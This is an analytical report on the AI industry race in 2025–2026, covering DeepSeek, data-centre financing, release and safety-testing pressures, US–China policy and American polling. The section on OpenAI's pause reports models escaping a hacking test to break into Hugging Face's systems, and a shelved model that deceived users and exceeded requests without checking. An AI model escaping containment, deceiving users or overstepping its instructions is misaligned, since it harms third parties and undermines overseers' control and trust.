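In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, gave the big American companies a reason to spend less. It grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and named AGI as its goal. It released a language model called V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, which it had built from V3, on 20 January 2025.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1 but kept its methods secret. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American mathematics contest, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1. DeepSeek published a description of its method and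 let anyone download and use the model. It also charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price.

Investors were most alarmed by a cost of $5.6 million, which many people took to be the price of building R1. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time to train, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first American export controls.

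The figure covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, the price of the chips, and R1, which came later. DeepSeek eventually put the extra cost of training R1 at $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, which would mean DeepSeek was a well-equipped laboratory rather than the low-budget operation described in headlines.

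V3 was still cheap compared with GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million, though that figure includes experiments. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that month that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling quickly for years, and that V3 was roughly in line with the trend. He was defending export controls on a competitor, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but one would expect better chips and methods to lower costs over two years.

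On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors feared that if a good model needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. The fear did not last, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

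The four big American companies reported their results within the next two weeks, and none cut its spending plans. Microsoft kept to the $80 billion it had announced on 3 January for its financial year. Meta kept to the $60–65 billion it had announced on 24 January, four days after R1 came out. Alphabet announced $75 billion on 4 February, although analysts had expected less than $60 billion, and Amazon announced about $100 billion on 6 February. The plans totalled roughly $320 billion, and the companies later exceeded them.

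This spending was not a response to DeepSeek, since two of the four plans were public before the shares fell and companies do not draw up budgets of this size in a fortnight. But it does help to show what the companies wanted. A company that needed only a model of a certain quality would have welcomed the chance to spend less, while one that wanted the best model, or expected cheaper AI to attract more customers, would spend the same amount and get more for it. Nadella gave the second of these reasons on the day the shares fell, when he predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient.

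Altman called DeepSeek's R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning release them sooner. Four days later OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, including to free users. The release date is weak evidence that OpenAI sped up, because Altman had said on 17 January that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek's methods.

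### Paying for the data centres

On 21 January, the day after R1's release, President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. SoftBank was to handle the finance and OpenAI the operations. The other founding investors were Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The partners said they would start spending $100 billion immediately. Musk, by then a competitor, replied that they did not have the money.

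Stargate is more a name for several separate arrangements than a single company with $500 billion to spend. At its first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings with money from lenders and investors. Oracle leases them and fills them with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. The sites the partners had named by September 2025 would cost more than $400 billion over three years.

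Such arrangements depend on long contracts, which a cloud company can show to its lenders. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year from 2027. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in early 2026 at $25 billion, so OpenAI had promised one supplier more than twice that amount each year. In November 2025 Altman put all of OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later the company was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030.

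Suppliers also invest in their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. The two companies never completed that deal, and Nvidia committed $30 billion in February 2026 instead. Its competitor AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to a tenth of AMD's shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed AMD's chips. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

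These deals let a developer order more computing power than it could otherwise afford. They also make a supplier's sales depend partly on its own money, so if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both an investment and a customer. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor with a stake in two competitors has less reason to care which of them reaches AGI first, even though its money helps both go faster.

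Until recently the largest companies could pay for their data centres out of profits, but that is changing. According to Fitzgerald, the combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before. Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet had also signed commitments for $924 billion of future purchases.

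The companies are therefore borrowing. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Some of the borrowing does not appear in the companies' own accounts. Meta owns a fifth of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings when they are ready. Other investors pay for the rest, so capex figures understate how much is being built for Meta.

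The Bank published its estimate in November 2026 as part of a warning about financial stability. It calculated that six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) have a potential exposure of just over $4 trillion. This includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The figure is the total the companies owe or might have to pay, not a forecast of losses. The Bank is concerned that lenders, suppliers and customers now depend on one another so much that trouble at one could spread to others. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Bank as calling the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

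Whether the companies recover their spending depends largely on what people will pay for AI. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) gives figures that OpenAI's investors passed to the press.

| Billions of US dollars | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenAI's operating loss | 9.3 | 12.3 |

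In the second quarter OpenAI spent nearly $3 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were unhappy that OpenAI was growing much more slowly. OpenAI may have accepted its losses in order to move faster, but many young companies also lose money when they expect to grow, and the losses alone don't show which explanation is right.

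Computing power is a large part of these costs. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's spending on it at $16.3 billion in 2025, up from $5.8 billion in 2024, with the 2025 figure split about equally between research and running models for users. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing power in 2025. The two companies' combined spending equals about 6% of the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the cloud companies build years ahead of demand, but most of the new capacity was clearly not for the two best-known AGI developers.

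There is good evidence of demand from other customers. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Part of the demand is circular, however, since AI developers pay their cloud bills partly with investors' money.

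Executives also explain the spending mainly in terms of customers. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) when it reports its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the demand for AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it would have been more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. Investors were less sure, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, partly because its search business was growing more slowly. Executives have good reason to talk to nervous shareholders about paying customers rather than a distant goal, so their silence on superintelligence is only modest evidence that Amazon and Google are not pursuing it.

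### Release dates, researchers and testing time

A rival's influence is easier to see in decisions about releases, hiring and testing than in spending figures.

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and within minutes OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to publish at 10 a.m. and that Anthropic had moved its announcement 15 minutes earlier. The change was a very direct response to a rival, but it affected press coverage rather than the pace of research.

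In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff that OpenAI would put off work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had gone ahead anyway. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date, because the company had been working on the model for months. Even by her account, OpenAI had changed its priorities because of a competitor.

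Competition for researchers became much more expensive in the summer of 2025. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed users that April. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that Altman was exaggerating and that such sums were for a handful of senior posts. The New York Times reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, more than 20 times OpenAI's total spending in 2016.

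OpenAI reacted to Meta's offers much as it had to DeepMind's counteroffers ten years before. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home, and said the company was revising its pay. Bids of this size suggest that Meta thought it was behind and that this mattered. They don't show that it was racing to AGI in particular, since a very good researcher could also be worth a great deal to Meta's advertising business, which brings in most of its money.

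Shorter safety testing would be stronger evidence of a race. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, while one person who tested GPT-4 had six months. The testers blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI answered that it had automated many of the tests and could do them faster. This is probably true, but automated tests mainly find problems that someone has thought to test for.

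The companies have also changed their safety rules to account for competition. Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it needs for dangerous capabilities. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 not to train models beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safety measures. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

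These two changes may be the clearest signs of a race between companies in the period, because each company wrote that it might do less for safety in response to what others did. But they are changes to rules, and it is harder to find a model that a company released with weaker safeguards because of a rival.

### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI did several things one would not expect of a company in an all-out race. In July some of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Soon afterwards OpenAI found signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's framework.

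On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. It gave the break-in and the tests of Astra as its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned run remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

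The pause is more convincing because it disadvantaged OpenAI at a time when Anthropic was growing faster and shareholders were complaining. But nobody outside the company could check the reasons for it. 刘 reports that some people online suspected it was marketing, or a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Altman also said the pause would affect later releases but not the next one, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks.

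OpenAI's decision about its next model is better evidence. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. OpenAI held it back even though it had described it as the best available at programming, science and several other kinds of work.

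There are some reasons for caution. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, points out that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, when the industry was under pressure over safety. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company might hold it back for commercial reasons alone. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, in a race where only being first mattered, OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra and fixed it later.

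On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has since argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and that common rules would let each laboratory slow down with a clearer idea of what the others must do. OpenAI thus described competitive pressure as real in the same months in which it twice chose to resist it, despite what it stood to lose.

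## 2025 and 2026: what governments are doing

OpenAI called for common rules, which only governments could make binding. But in 2025 the US government was removing rules on AI and promising to win a race against China, while China's leaders were pressing factories, hospitals and public offices to use AI. The two countries are competing over AI, but specialists disagree about whether they are racing to AGI.

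### The American plan to win

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. Among other things, the order had required developers to report on their most advanced models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke it, arguing that Biden had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, so R1 cannot have been the reason.

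On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration planned to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres, discourage states from passing their own AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the armed forces. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, including one to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, cloud services and models.

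This language describes a race, but not clearly a race to AGI. Sacks said winning would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is a contest for customers, which has no fixed end and in which second place can be worth a great deal. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had disproved, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Trump has sounded more as if he expects a single winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

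In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. Stanford HAI describes its goal as faster discovery and innovation, which the Department of Energy is to pursue using AI, government supercomputers and scientific data. This differs from the request a congressional commission had made a year earlier, which was for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. The size of the Genesis Mission depends on Congress, because the president cannot fund it by executive order.

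In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, again in the name of American dominance. If a government drops rules it would otherwise have kept, it is giving something up for speed, which is one condition of a race. But *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026), a brief for the research institute Data & Society, describes AI deregulation as part of a wider effort to dismantle the federal regulatory agencies. An administration that wants fewer rules anyway sacrifices little by removing them. Chen also argues that deregulation is only part of the administration's approach, which includes very large government projects in pursuit of technological dominance.

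### Selling chips to a rival

Chip exports are a better test of American intentions than speeches, because refusing to sell chips to China costs American companies money.

The Biden administration issued a rule in its last days that would have extended chip controls to much of the world and restricted exports of the most advanced models' parameters. Trump's administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The new administration had also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls, but that summer it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is an improved version of the H100, one of the chips that the October 2022 controls were meant to keep out of China.

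Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, warned that the sales threatened a key advantage of American AI over Chinese AI, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. His policy makes sense in a contest over markets, but little sense for a government that believes AGI is near and will go to whoever has the most computing power. Rendall and colleagues conclude from the repeated loosening of controls that the US government "has not consistently adopted a racing posture".

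China's government limited imports of H200 chips to protect domestic chipmakers, even though the country's AI developers were short of computing power, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken the chips. China's leaders accepted slower progress in AI to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. They might have made the same choice if they expected a long race to AGI, so the import limits suggest a lack of urgency more than a lack of ambition.

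### What each government spends

Stanford HAI counts about $20 billion of US public grants and contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025. Public spending grew quickly to reach $5.9 billion in 2024, but that is about 7% of the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas estimated a crash programme to build AGI would cost.

Most of this money does not go to anything like such a programme. Grants made up $5.1 billion of the 2024 total, and almost 80% of them came from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services, which pays for medical research. The Defense Department led in contracts, with about $600 million. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed doubling non-military spending on AI research every year, which would have brought it to $8 billion in 2024, well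 above what the government spent on grants.

The official count is probably too low. The Defense Department asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Transformer, more than twice what Stanford HAI records for it, and public contract data leave out classified work. Even if the true total were several times higher, companies and their investors would still be paying for nearly all American AI development. The government could also become a shareholder in AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 2026) gives Congress the background to that idea, but presents it mainly as a way to share the wealth that AI creates.

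Comparisons between the United States and China usually start from private investment, which was 23 times as large in the United States in 2025. The ratio varies greatly with the period and the kinds of money included. The table uses Stanford HAI's figures.

| Billions of US dollars | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 to 1 |
| of which generative AI | 163.6 | 1.5 | 110 to 1 |
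| Private investment in AI, 2013–2025 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 6 to 1 |
| The same, plus known public money | 778 | 316 | 2.5 to 1 |

The last row adds the American grants and contracts to the US total, and adds to the Chinese total the estimated $184 billion that Chinese government guidance funds put into AI companies from 2000 to 2023. The comparison is rough, because the periods do not match and research grants are different from share purchases. But it shows how far the 23-to-1 ratio understates Chinese spending by leaving out the guidance funds.

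That ratio also leaves out spending by Chinese companies that fund their own AI work, such as DeepSeek and the internet company Alibaba, which plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Alibaba's yearly average of about $18 billion is more than all Chinese private investment in 2025. The generative AI row is especially misleading because companies like these build many of China's leading models. American companies also fund their own AI work, and they spend much more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of $378.5 billion in 2025. A full comparison would therefore still show a large American lead, though one much smaller than 23 to 1.

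The estimate for guidance funds comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which found that government funds spread their money over more of the country than private funds do and back companies with weaker records. Private investors often follow. Of the AI companies funded by both, 71% received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Some of China's private investment may therefore depend on an earlier government decision. The companies that government funds chose later grew faster than those chosen by private funds, but it is unclear whether they produced enough innovation to justify the cost.

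With guidance funds included, China spends more than the figures for private investment show, but these funds are not a good way to race to AGI. A government that wanted to build AGI quickly would concentrate money and chips in a few laboratories, as Levin and Maas imagined, rather than spread them among local companies.

In March 2025 China announced a national venture fund for AI and many other advanced technologies. Officials hope it will attract $138 billion over 20 years, or about $7 billion a year on average, partly from local governments and private investors. Many reports wrongly treated the $138 billion as a sum the government was about to spend.

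The Chinese state's role appears larger when measured by the number of computers. According to Stanford HAI, China had 85 large AI supercomputers that were wholly or partly public by 2025, compared with 41 in North America. These counts don't account for the computers' size, and private companies own most of the world's large AI clusters.

### What Beijing wants from AI

China's State Council issued its main AI policy, "AI Plus", in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. Officials are to promote its use in science, manufacturing, consumer goods, healthcare, education and government. The State Council set targets of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and did not mention AGI or superintelligence in the policy.

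Under the five-year plan it adopted in March 2026, China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. In the same plan, Chinese leaders call for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on chips. "Explore" is cautious by comparison, which suggests that chips matter more to them than AGI.

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries, and that AGI is not their goal. They particularly favour "embodied AI", which includes robots and self-driving cars, because China already makes the batteries, sensors and motors these machines need. Embodied AI is a priority in the five-year plan and a main target of the new venture fund.

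Chan did see a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but for making chips. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, and according to Chan, American restrictions on Huawei and then the export controls of 2022 and 2023 made this an urgent national effort. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Chinese manufacturers still struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers because they cannot buy the best equipment, but they hope to increase output fivefold within a year or two.

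This is the clearest case since 2022 of one state speeding up because of what the other did. It meets the response condition for a race, and China has also made a sacrifice by turning away better foreign chips. But China's goal is to do without American suppliers, which it would have good reasons to want even if nobody believed in AGI.

There are also signs that China's leaders are interested in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, called for attention to the development of AGI. The state supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI and thinks AGI will need a body. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have named AGI as an aim. The Jamestown Foundation even argues that AGI has quietly become central to Beijing's AI strategy.

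This evidence is weaker than the evidence for diffusion. China's leaders have set numerical targets for the use of AI and directed funds towards robots and chips, but their support for AGI consists mostly of brief mentions in long documents, and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power. Chinese companies also release many of their best models with open weights, which lets American competitors study and use them. A government that expected AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage would have reason to stop this. But companies that are behind gain users by giving models away, and Beijing might be less willing to allow this if Chinese companies took the lead.

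### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned in 2018 that talk of a race could help to start one, now argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He does not think everyone who tells it is insincere.

Part of the argument is that those who warn about China stand to benefit. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the need to beat it as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for government and let developers train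 models on copyrighted work. Opponents of a Californian safety bill in 2024 told voters that it would let China take the lead. The Wire China has described American executives using fear of Chinese AGI to ask for more energy and fewer state laws.

Some American officials came to see AGI as a race because they were worried about catastrophe, and they had no products to sell. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the analyst Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review, traces part of this view to researchers who wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to what China might do if it reached AGI first. According to Transformer, people with this view helped design the 2022 export controls.

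A claim can serve someone's interests and still be true, so the case depends mainly on the evidence from China. That evidence strongly supports the sceptics on government policy. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of building AGI, while Brookings describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress" by making models cheaper to run, getting more people to use them and putting them into machines. Chinese companies have fewer chips and less capital, so they would probably lose a contest of scale and have good reason to compete in other ways.

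Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" may still be too strong. Chinese leaders called AI "a new focus of international competition" in their 2017 plan, before most American politicians had thought much about it. But that passage was about AI in general, while he is writing about a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

### The case that the contest is real

Few of those who see a real contest claim that Beijing already views AGI as Silicon Valley does. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes writes that AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community and might never be, but he also finds that it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. In the first of his four phases, the United States and China both pursue AGI. In the later phases, one country is close to AGI, then one has it, and finally both do. Stokes thinks each phase brings its own dangers, including war.

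Stokes advises the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. This is advice for a race, but he does not believe that the winner would automatically dominate the world, because a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail.

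Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has more confidence in the value of being first. In 2024 he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. The allies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming democracies, and would have military superiority over any that refused. Anthropic, which expects "transformative" AI by 2028, later published a post comparing two scenarios for that year. In the one it considers better, the United States has tightened its chip controls and kept its lead in computing power. Anthropic argues that this would also give the best chance of engaging China on safety.

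Anthropic accuses three Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in holding these companies back, but if the accusation is right, it is good evidence that Chinese companies are trying hard to keep up with American ones. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese state, and distillation is better suited to staying close behind a competitor than to overtaking it. Chan told Congress that distillation explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations. He estimated that their best models were several months or more behind the American ones.

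Another argument is about incentives and does not depend on what China is doing now. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the contest will intensify as AGI comes nearer. In a separate study, RAND researchers used game theory to examine when a state would speed up, given the advantage of being first and the dangers of uncontrolled AI, misuse and war. In their model, the incentives favour acceleration until states create ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. The model gives a reason why a calm period might not last, but it cannot show that anyone is racing, because its result depends on how much the researchers assume states value coming first.

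The two camps partly agree, despite their slogans. Chan denies that Beijing is chasing AGI but still wants to keep strict controls on the best chips. American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for leadership in AI "beyond dispute" but insists that the Chinese measure success differently. Daniel Remler of CNAS regards Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat but wants policymakers to stop thinking in terms of a race and assess how dangerous Chinese models are in themselves.

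The main disagreement is about what China would do if AGI seemed close. Levin and Maas argue that governments have little reason to race until they think heavy spending would soon produce AGI. If they are right, China's current priorities are a poor guide to its later ones. On the evidence up to late 2026, the United States and China are competing over chips, markets and military uses of AI, but are not yet racing to build AGI. The evidence is stronger on what governments have published and spent than on what Chinese leaders privately intend.

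### How the story could come true

Rendall and colleagues accept that China does not appear to be racing, so they think the American story of a race is dangerous. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is seeking a permanent advantage through AGI, they may feel compelled to seek one too, which would confirm the Americans' original fear.

Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to create three dangers. The United States might lose it. Either side might risk war if it feared the other was about to gain a decisive lead, and a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, would be more likely to turn into a war. Both sides might also cut back on safety work and lose control of the AI they built. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend cooperation on safety research, which they think could succeed even if attempts to limit AI development failed.

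There is a little direct evidence that the language matters. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that its opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, and advocates of regulation in any country may blame foreigners for their difficulties.

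China's chip programme is stronger evidence for the general mechanism. American officials restricted chip exports to slow China, and China responded by building an industry that may eventually make the restrictions useless. But China was responding to an actual loss of supplies. Chinese leaders may likewise care less about American speeches than about the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centres. If so, a change in what American officials say would do little to prevent a race.

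### What the two governments have agreed

Bill Drexel of CNAS (April 2025) saw very limited prospects for cooperation between the United States and China, and blamed China's "diplomatic intransigence". The two governments have talked more since then but have put little in writing.

At first the United States and China each built their own group of partners. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries endorsed at a summit in Paris. In Shanghai on 26 July, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a 13-point plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in the city. Such a body could help countries agree on rules and give poorer ones access to the technology. It would also give China more influence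 over the rules and could win its companies new users, so the proposal is compatible with rivalry. In December the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promised to strengthen their supply chains for chips and AI.

The United States and China resumed direct talks on AI in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The US government then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. Neither government agreed to limit what it or its companies may build.

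The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, but both governments included it in their written accounts.

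Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target or that one approves hundreds in an hour, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which was happening. A written agreement would have the same weakness. It would also cover only military uses of AI, leaving both countries free to develop AGI as fast as they could.

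## 2025 and 2026: public concern and calls to slow down

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has limited how fast companies may develop AI, but most Americans want slower development. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said publicly that they wanted this too, and some of their customers sued them for saying so.

### American opinion

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys of US adults. In every one, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the answers people can choose from. The table shows three of the five surveys and a separate AP-NORC poll on the pace of development.

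| Pollster and date (2026) | Adults surveyed | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% in between |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Effect of AI on day-to-day life | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Effect of AI on society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |
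| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. This is probably because Pew offers a middle answer, which many people with mildly favourable views choose.

Pew's ratio was only about two to one in 2021. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which may have made AI sound more harmless. Pew treats the two results as one trend, and the wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

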